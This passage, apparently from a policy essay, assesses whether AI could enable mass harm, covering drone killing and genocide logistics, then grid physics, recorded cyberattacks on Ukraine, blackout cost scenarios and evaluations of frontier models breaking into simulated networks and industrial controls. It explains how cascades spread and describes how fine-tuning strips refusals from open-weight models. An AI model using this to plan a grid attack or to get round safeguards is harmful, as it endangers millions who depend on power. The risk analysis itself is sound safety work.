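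The conclusion still holds for two other reasons. First, the drones would need crews even if software replaced the pilots. If one crew can manage ten flights a day, 4.5 million flights take 450,000 crew-days, or 5,000 crews working for three months. Second, the drones have a range of 20 kilometres, so to kill people on several continents, somebody would have to take drones to each one.

Maas and colleagues point out that a government that wants to kill indiscriminately already has more destructive weapons than drones. Drones would also let it choose whom to kill. The paper mentions mass internal repression and genocide as an under-explored exception to its conclusion, but this exception deserves more weight. A million deaths in one country would be a catastrophe by any other standard, but would fall outside the paper's definition, which requires several regions to be affected.

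### Which people are within reach

A state with the resources of Israel or the United States can kill many prominent people who live in the open, even in a hostile capital, if it is willing to spend months or years on each operation. Even with AI, it cannot kill anyone anywhere, because it cannot reliably find someone who gives up electronics and stays underground. Nobody has shown a way to kill thousands of chosen people scattered across many countries, since each border and each unfamiliar city again requires agents, smugglers and pilots. Terrorists are much further from this capability because they lack both the surveillance data and the weapons.

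AI already helps armies kill selected people, at least in war zones. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, software selected and tracked thousands of people in Gaza and officers barely checked the selections, though piloted aircraft still dropped the bombs. In Ukraine, aiming is partly automatic, but a person usually picks the target. No army has publicly demonstrated automated target selection and automated aiming together on a large scale.

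Given the evidence, this threat is most plausible when the attacker targets whole groups in territory it controls or can fly over. The government there may hold identity records, phone data and camera footage for everyone. Short-range drones are enough, because their crews can drive to the victims' streets. An attacker trying to destroy a group may also accept errors that a careful assassin would not.

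In Rwanda in 1994, killers used lists, roadblocks and identity cards that recorded ethnicity to find and murder at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. They chose their victims without AI, but the killing required a great many people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 took part, roughly one for every two or three victims. A government with a list like Lavender's and today's drones could do the same with thousands of trained crew members, most of whom would never see a victim up close. It would still have to find those crew members, and any of them could refuse.

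## What it takes to black out a city

Hackers can sometimes cut off electricity from another country, while a massacre by drone still needs crews near the victims. In 2016, hackers caused a blackout in Kyiv that lasted about an hour. In the most alarming scenarios, tens of millions of people lose power for weeks. This difference is mostly due to how power grids fail and recover.

### How a grid stays in balance

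Power stations feed high-voltage lines, which carry electricity over long distances. Transformers at substations then lower the voltage, and local lines deliver the electricity to customers. Knake (2017) counts 55,000 substations and 200,000 miles of high-voltage lines in the United States.

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Operators judge the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators in most large power stations spin in step with this frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the extra energy comes from their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops across the whole grid.

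If a large power station suddenly disconnects, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

*f* × *d* / (2*H*) hertz per second.

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *d* is the lost power as a share of the generating capacity then running, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines alone could supply that capacity. Suppose a European grid loses 10% of its supply and *H* is four seconds. The frequency falls by 50 × 0.1 / 8, or about 0.6 hertz, each second. European grids start to cut off customers automatically at 49 hertz, and this one would reach that level in 1.6 seconds if nothing responded. No human operator can act that fast, so automatic controls raise the output of other generators and batteries.

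If other measures are not enough, operators cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In February 2021, cold weather shut down many of Texas's power stations, and the operators disconnected millions of homes, some of them for days. Even so, the Texas grid came within about five minutes of total collapse.

Operators in control rooms rely on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. It brings them readings from substations and carries their commands to open or close breakers, which are large switches. Protective relays measure current, voltage or frequency and open a breaker when the reading is dangerous for the equipment, without a command from the control room.

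### How failures spread and how power comes back

The relays that protect equipment can also spread a failure. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, together bring 240 megawatts to a city. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each. Their relays disconnect them, and the city goes dark. If the operators had kept the total to 200 megawatts, losing one line would have been harmless. Operators routinely plan for the loss of any single large component, but an attacker may disconnect several at once.

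A cascading blackout is a power failure that spreads as each lost line or generator overloads others. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept the alarms in a control room silent. The resulting cascade cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) lists what American operators can do to stop a cascade, such as running every available generator, importing power from neighbouring grids and deliberately disconnecting customers.

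Restoring power after a total blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. A few, often hydroelectric dams, can start by themselves. Operators use these to start other stations and reconnect customers in small blocks, so that supply and demand stay balanced. They join the separate areas once their frequencies match. After the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, most people got it back within two days, though some Americans waited four.

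These recoveries were fairly quick because the relays had disconnected the equipment before overloads could ruin it. Replacing ruined equipment takes far longer. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and delivery can take years. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026), the United States lacks the capacity to make transformers for the highest voltages. If one transformer fails, operators can usually send power by another route, so a city rarely stays dark for long, but losing dozens in the same region could mean months of power rationing.

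### Cyberattacks on record

Hackers first caused a blackout on 23 December 2015, in western Ukraine. They had spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. The security company Dragos reports in *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that they took over the control systems remotely and manually opened breakers at 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers to slow down the repair, but crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Most accounts say the power was back within six hours. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, put the outage at roughly three hours.

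The attack on Kyiv a year later was more automated, with software opening the breakers. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) describes it as the first known blackout caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. Even so, the outage was shorter than the one in 2015. One-fifth of the city's residents lost power until crews again switched it back on by hand. Part of the malware was meant to disable protective relays, which might have let the repair damage equipment, but that part failed because of programming mistakes. US prosecutors blame both attacks on the Russian military intelligence unit that later released NotPetya.

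In April 2022, the same group tried an updated version of the malware on a Ukrainian energy company, about two months after breaking into its network. Ukrainian officials said about two million people would have lost power if defenders had not found the malware in time. The security company Mandiant reported that the hackers caused an outage that October during a wave of missile strikes, but nobody has published the number of customers affected.

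On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged control equipment and cut the operators' remote connection, but the farms kept generating. They had been in the heating plant's network for months, but security software blocked the program meant to wipe its computers, and the heat stayed on.

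The longest shutdown was in Britain. Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*, relays a *Telegraph* report that a small plant went offline in July. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, is more cautious about who did it. Officials said the attack had not threatened the wider grid (Ynetnews, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*, 2026). A grid that can cope with suddenly losing its largest power station can go without a small one for days without a blackout.

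*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Smaller intrusions have occurred. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks, including those of energy companies, for at least five years. The agencies believed that the group was preparing for a possible war, but it had not disrupted any power supply.

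The hackers in Ukraine prepared for months, but the power was out for only a few hours, mainly because they left the heavy equipment intact and crews could operate it by hand. A utility in another country that has automated its substations and cut its field staff may need longer to restore power manually than the Ukrainian companies did.

### Missiles and drones have done far more damage

Physical attacks have caused much larger and longer blackouts in Ukraine than cyberattacks have. In November 2022, after a month of Russian strikes on the energy system, President Zelensky said that more than 10 million people were without electricity. Just one day without power for 10 million people would total 240 million person-hours (people multiplied by hours without power), at least 70 times the total from the 2015 cyberattack.

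Missiles and drones also destroy equipment, so closing a breaker does not restore power. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Repair crews had to replace turbines and transformers, often at sites that Russia then bombed again. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both kinds of attack on 2 December 2026. While Russian strikes were causing prolonged outages in Kyiv, pro-Russian hackers defaced the website where residents looked up information about the outages.

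Russia has skilled hackers, years of practice attacking Ukraine's grid and a strong motive to black it out. If it could do so reliably with software, it would have less need to launch thousands of expensive missiles and drones at power stations. Cyberattacks can still be dangerous, because a state can use them where it would not dare to fire missiles.

### GovAI's estimate of a $100 billion attack

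*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. The paper puts that at roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record.

If a hundred million people lost power for a week (168 hours), the outage would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about four orders of magnitude more than the 2015 attack in Ukraine. That attack caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outage (225,000 customers for six hours), which gives a ratio of about 12,000. However, a customer is a household or business with a meter, and if each represents 2.5 people, the ratio drops to about 5,000. If the outage also lasted three hours rather than six, the ratio is about 10,000.

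The $100 billion cost estimate is plausible too. Spread over 16.8 billion person-hours, it comes to about $6 per person-hour. Official estimates put the US cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. If 40 million Americans lost power for an average of one day, each person-hour cost roughly $4 to $10. A week-long blackout might cost more per hour, as food spoils and water systems fail, or less, as businesses find ways to keep working.

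GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, and slow repairs would keep the power off. Or an attacker could start a cascading failure and then keep interfering with the restoration. The equipment would survive, but the attacker would have to stay inside the networks for days while engineers search for intruders, replace computers and take over the controls by hand.

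The second approach also gives defenders time to change the grid. Stockton proposes dividing it into preplanned islands, each covering several states, if a cascade seems unavoidable. Electrical disturbances could not cross between islands, though malware still could. A serious drawback is that California and a few other regions could not generate enough electricity for everyone on their own. Because cascades spread so fast, the president might also have to order the separation based on intelligence warnings, which an enemy could fake to trick the United States into splitting its own grid.

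### Why coordination is the bottleneck

GovAI finds no single technical problem that prevents a $100 billion attack. Attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets. They need people who can break into networks, understand the control equipment at each site and predict how the whole grid will react. The separate attacks also have to work at the right moments.

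An attack becomes harder as the number of sites that must fail together grows. Suppose an attack requires 50 sites, and each intrusion has a 90% chance of working. If the attackers prepare exactly 50 sites, the chance that every intrusion works is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Preparing 70 would give 63 successes on average, so they would almost certainly reach 50 if the failures were independent. But each extra site is another place where defenders might discover them. If each has a 2% chance of exposing the whole plan beforehand, the chance that none of the 70 exposes it is only 24%.

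The need for specialists also determines whether a grid attack is a mass-scale weapon. An attack on a whole country doesn't qualify as long as each additional target requires more specialists, even though the attackers work remotely. It would qualify if AI agents could do the specialists' work. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that AI-enabled cyberattacks can rival physical ones. For that to be true of an attack on a national grid, the agents would have to manage many intrusions at once and respond to repairs as quickly as crews made them.

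Changes in the grid may make a coordinated attack harder or easier. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Surfing the Wave* (2025), solar panels, batteries and other scattered sources of power greatly increase the number of targets that an adversary must disrupt. That helps defenders if the targets differ. But Idaho National Laboratory reports that Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of essential components such as batteries, control systems and inverters, which convert the output of solar panels and batteries into alternating current. If thousands of solar farms use the same inverter, one flaw may expose them all, and having more targets gives much less protection.

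### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

GovAI examined which scenarios should make AI companies and governments take costly precautions, and concluded that the $100 billion attack is a poor basis for them, for reasons that depend on the attacker. An AI that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably already be creating more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may be able to do it without AI, and fear of retaliation seems to hold them back outside war, so making the attack easier for them would have an unclear effect on the risk.

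GovAI judges attacks causing $10 billion of damage to be "qualitatively easier" and possibly more useful as a threshold. At the $6 per person-hour used above, $10 billion corresponds to about 1.7 billion person-hours, or 70 million people without power for one day, which is not much larger than the accidental blackout of 2003. Such an attack may be easier because an attacker who could start a cascade of that size would not have to destroy any transformers or prevent engineers from restoring the grid.

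A lower threshold would also give an earlier warning. A safety rule that applies only to AI capable of causing $100 billion of damage could leave out extra safeguards for a much weaker system that might still help someone cause the worst cyber blackout in history. But a lower threshold would cover more systems, including some that add little to what skilled hackers can already do.

### The Lloyd's scenario

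*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes an older and more pessimistic scenario. According to Insurance Journal's summary, hackers black out 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power and costing the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Fortune (2015) gives the likelihood as 1 in 200, a common benchmark for insurers, who have to be able to survive a once-in-200-years disaster. There have been no attacks of this size, so the figure could not have been calculated from past ones.

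The middle version of the scenario involves almost the same amount of disruption as GovAI's, although its costs look far higher. Half the power returns after three days and 90% after 21. If it returns at a steady pace between those dates, the average person is without power for about 7.7 days, which makes 17 billion person-hours in total. The direct losses are $130 billion, or just under $8 per person-hour. The headline cost of $544 billion is higher because it also includes lost economic output over the following five years.

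The least convincing part of the scenario is that damaged generators would cause a blackout lasting weeks. The malware damages 50 generators that provide about a tenth of the region's capacity. Losing them all at once could well start a cascade of failures, but most of the undamaged stations could then restart within about a day. Suppose the region normally has 15% more capacity than its peak demand. Without the 50 generators, its capacity would still be 103.5% of peak demand. To leave the region with only half of what it needed at peak, hackers would have to destroy about 57% of its capacity, or some 280 generators of the same average size.

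This calculation is too optimistic for a grid with no spare capacity on its hottest or coldest days, or one whose lines cannot carry power to where people need it. The Lloyd's scenario also assumes that companies would wait to reconnect their generators until they understood what had damaged the others. Such caution is realistic. In 2021, criminals encrypted the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The company shut down the pipeline for about five days, although the attack had not reached the equipment that runs it. Power companies would face far more pressure to restart, but a second wave of attacks could convince them that waiting was safer.

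Experts also disagree about how well defences would work. In a memo for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake judged that security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable adversary. Johansmeyer (2025) stresses that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, and finds no significant civil unrest in the blackouts he compares. Both can be right, as in Ukraine, where the hackers got past the security measures but engineers restored the power within hours.

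### A city for hours and a country for weeks

If a city of one million people loses power for six hours, they lose 6 million person-hours. If a country of 50 million loses it for two weeks, they lose 16.8 billion, which is 2,800 times as much. The cyberattacks on record are smaller than the first of these, while GovAI's scenario and the middle version of the Lloyd's scenario are about as large as the second:

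| Blackout | People without power | Duration | Million person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 (cyberattack) | about 580,000 | about an hour | 0.6 |
| Western Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | about 560,000 | 3–6 hours | 1.7–3.4 |
| Ukraine, November 2022 (missiles and drones) | 10 million | one day (assumed) | 240 |
| North America, 2003 (accident) | 50 million | one day on average (assumed) | 1,200 |
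| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | one week | 16,800 |
| Lloyd's middle scenario | 93 million | up to three weeks or more | about 17,000 |

Other scenarios fall in between. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Integrated Infrastructure* (2020) describes an attack on the south and east of Britain that affects 9 to 13 million customers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an attacker who cuts off about one million American customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without making retaliation certain. At 2.5 people per customer and $6 lost per person-hour, the outage would have to last nearly three days to cause even $1 billion in losses. Crews in Ukraine restored power much faster, so the attacker would also need to delay repairs.

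The harm to people can grow faster than the length of a blackout, because many essential services can run only briefly without the grid. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Water towers keep taps running until they empty, and the pumps that refill them need power. Mobile phone masts often have batteries that last only a few hours. In Texas in 2021, when power cuts lasted for days in freezing weather, the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. A six-hour blackout in mild weather might kill very few people, even in a city of ten million.

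Skilled state hackers have blacked out part of a city for an hour and part of a region for several hours. They could plausibly black out a whole city for a day next, especially if one failure sets off others. To keep a country dark for weeks, attackers would have to destroy equipment at many sites or repeatedly thwart repair crews, and no one has yet done either with software.

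## How much of a grid attack AI can now carry out

AI agents can already carry out some parts of a grid attack in test networks. They can break into a fairly well secured office network without human help, and they have taken control of industrial equipment in laboratories. Evaluators have not yet shown them attacking many utilities at once or keeping the power off despite repair crews' efforts to restore it.

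Much of the evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Some of its tests are short tasks that involve a single system. Others use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence.

### Measuring hacking skill in hours

Each short task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. A model's time horizon is how long an expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, counting the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

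In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate and almost sixfold at the new one. Leaving out any single model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

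AISI's tasks were then too easy to measure the limits of two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the revised rate, but Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison overstates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day. Even so, AISI found that both new models had clearly beaten the trend, though it could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

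A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to replace an expert for a day, because the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs and 80% reliability is poor for a long operation. An attack that required ten such tasks in a row, with no retries, would succeed about 11% of the time. However, the token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. When AISI removed the limit, the success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon.

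### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Cyber ranges test whether a model can link many attack steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), aims to steal sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Models start with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for short tasks.

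In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about 27% of sets of ten attempts, and six times or more in about 26%.

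Cooling Tower is closer to a grid attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at handling industrial equipment. The newer version solved the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

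These networks were small and had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. An attacker could keep trying under these conditions, and with a 30% chance per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. A low success rate would be more reassuring at a real company, where each failure might alert the security staff and make the next attempt harder.

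Whether AI can "solve" a range also depends on who built it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 completely took over two other simulated networks when nobody opposed them. The same model got only halfway through The Last Ones. One of the two networks had reused passwords and default logins, which real companies also have, though a well-run company would have fewer.

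### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range is much better protected than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in.

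Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes Zero Energy as a simulation of the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company is not an energy company, despite the range's name. The models had to gain administrator control of the research systems. The published descriptions mention no operational technology, so the results are not direct evidence about attacks on breakers or turbines. They are still relevant to grid attacks because hackers often reach control systems through the office network, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

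AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but that would be high enough for most attackers.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
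|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the models an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

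AISI listed several reasons for caution. It had switched off the safeguards that make the public models refuse such work. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI responded to alarms. One of Windows' defences was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that build up in a real company. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

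The lack of a response team is probably the most important of these. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted longer than a night shift, so a company with round-the-clock monitoring might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. Many small utilities cannot afford that monitoring. The safeguards matter less for a military attacker, which might obtain a version of the model without them. Nobody knows how much the accidental foothold helped.

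Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skill, describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what AI will find difficult.

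### AI against power and water equipment

In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published tests of AI agents on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved machinery. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, a time also given in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026).

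GovAI had said that one of the main limits on a large grid attack was the need for people who understand the control equipment at each site. Booz Allen's agents had not seen their target systems before, so the tests suggest that AI can supply some of that expertise. But moving one machine in a laboratory is much easier than causing a blackout, which requires knowing which machines matter and how the rest of the grid will respond when they stop. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when customers are alarmed.

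A second company, Frenos, tested planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and had them work out the steps to particular goals, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

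Frenos ran 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If it divided them evenly, each model made about 252, too many for luck to explain such large gaps. Some models may have refused the task rather than lacked the skill, but Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check. The models only wrote plans, and a plan that looks right may fail if a controller's settings differ from those it assumes. Frenos used simple software to guide the models, so they might do better with more elaborate tools.

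Attackers have begun to use AI against real industrial controllers. In August 2026, five American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, warned about attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run machinery in factories, power plants and waterworks. According to a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the attackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet and used AI to help write programs to attack them. Most of the activity was scouting, development and testing, and the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attacks.

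The warning therefore shows that AI is saving somebody work, but not that it has made a new kind of attack possible. Even clumsy experiments carry some risk, because industrial equipment can malfunction when it receives unexpected commands. A failed attack may still stop a pump.

### How soon anyone can download such a model

A company that keeps its model's weights private can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to trick its models, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals by training the model further, and the developer cannot recall it.

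In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

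A model with less than half the leaders' score can still be only a few months behind them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, compared two other Chinese models with older private ones. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter.

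The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, and a low price per attempt doesn't help an attacker if every attempt fails.

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected ranges. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

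OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, a downloadable model could match it between March and June 2027, though AISI cautions that the lag may change. Running the largest models will require a set of data-centre chips, which a criminal group could afford to rent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has about three trillion weights, which fill three terabytes of memory at one byte each.

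### Turning experts' estimates into a risk

Test scores do not show how much damage to expect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, tries to bridge this gap with nine models of different attacks, including attacks on small and large utilities. Each model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

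The researchers first estimate each number for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review. They estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and assigning a probability to each. Then they show experts AI's scores on two standard sets of hacking problems and ask how each number would change if attackers had AI that good. For one of the nine models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts.

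Each expert also gives a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value at random from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. If one expert thinks an attack has a 1% chance of success and another thinks 20%, both estimates affect the result.

Small changes can compound in such a model. Suppose an attack on a utility has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 60%, the attack succeeds nearly 8% of the time, about 2.5 times as often. If AI also increases the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 30% each, expected damage is about 5.5 times as high.

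The researchers estimated that the AI of 2025 had already raised the expected damage from seven of the nine attacks. They predicted significantly more damage once AI could reliably solve every problem in the two test sets. All four numbers contributed to the increase. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled groups. Its largest effects were on getting into a network, running harmful programs there and causing the final damage.

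The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models mostly predicted a smaller effect than the human experts did. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They are right, because the two test sets cover ordinary software rather than power equipment, and there are too few past blackouts to check the results against. The direction of the estimate is more credible than its size. AI has improved so much since 2025 that the higher of the researchers' two estimates is probably more relevant today.

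### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The skill that lets AI break into a network also lets the network's owner find and fix flaws first. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, as saying that large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Attackers can no longer use these flaws once people install the updates.

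Utilities are often slow to install security updates. Sabin notes that many are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems may interrupt service. A company that installs updates every week leaves a newly announced flaw open for an average of three and a half days. For a utility that can update a controller only during a yearly shutdown, the average is six months. If researchers announce 20 serious flaws a year in its equipment, about ten are open at any time. If AI raises the number to 200, about 100 are open, and attackers can read the announcements too. Faster discovery can therefore make a slow utility less safe, even while it makes most companies safer.

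Defenders could instead remove whole classes of flaws. A machine-checked proof can show that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory, whatever input it receives. In 2009, after years of work, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. AI has since greatly reduced the work such proofs require. But a proof does not stop someone who has stolen a password, and it would not have caught the configuration mistake in Zero Energy. Utilities also keep control equipment for decades, so proven software will be slow to reach many substations.

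Institutions also slow defenders down. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet let AI act as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker usually loses very little if its agent crashes a machine, but a utility's agent that wrongly disconnects a substation may cause the blackout it was supposed to prevent, so managers will want a person to approve the step.

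Running costs might also favor attackers. AISI found that models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so whoever can pay for longer runs gets better results. An attacker can spend all its money on one utility, while defenders have to protect all of them. At $168 per run this hardly matters, since even a small waterworks could afford to test itself. But if the best attacks came to cost $1 million each, a hostile state could still pay for them, while the waterworks could no longer afford to run the same attacks as tests.

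However, higher costs would favour only rich attackers, because they would also keep out criminals and small groups. Defenders can share costs too. If thousands of utilities use the same controller, its manufacturer or a government can pay once to search it for flaws. The price of a given level of skill has also been falling, as the two Astra models' costs on Zero Energy show.

Attackers seemed slow to take up AI at first. In early November, British officials had still not seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models. They exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical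 attacker.

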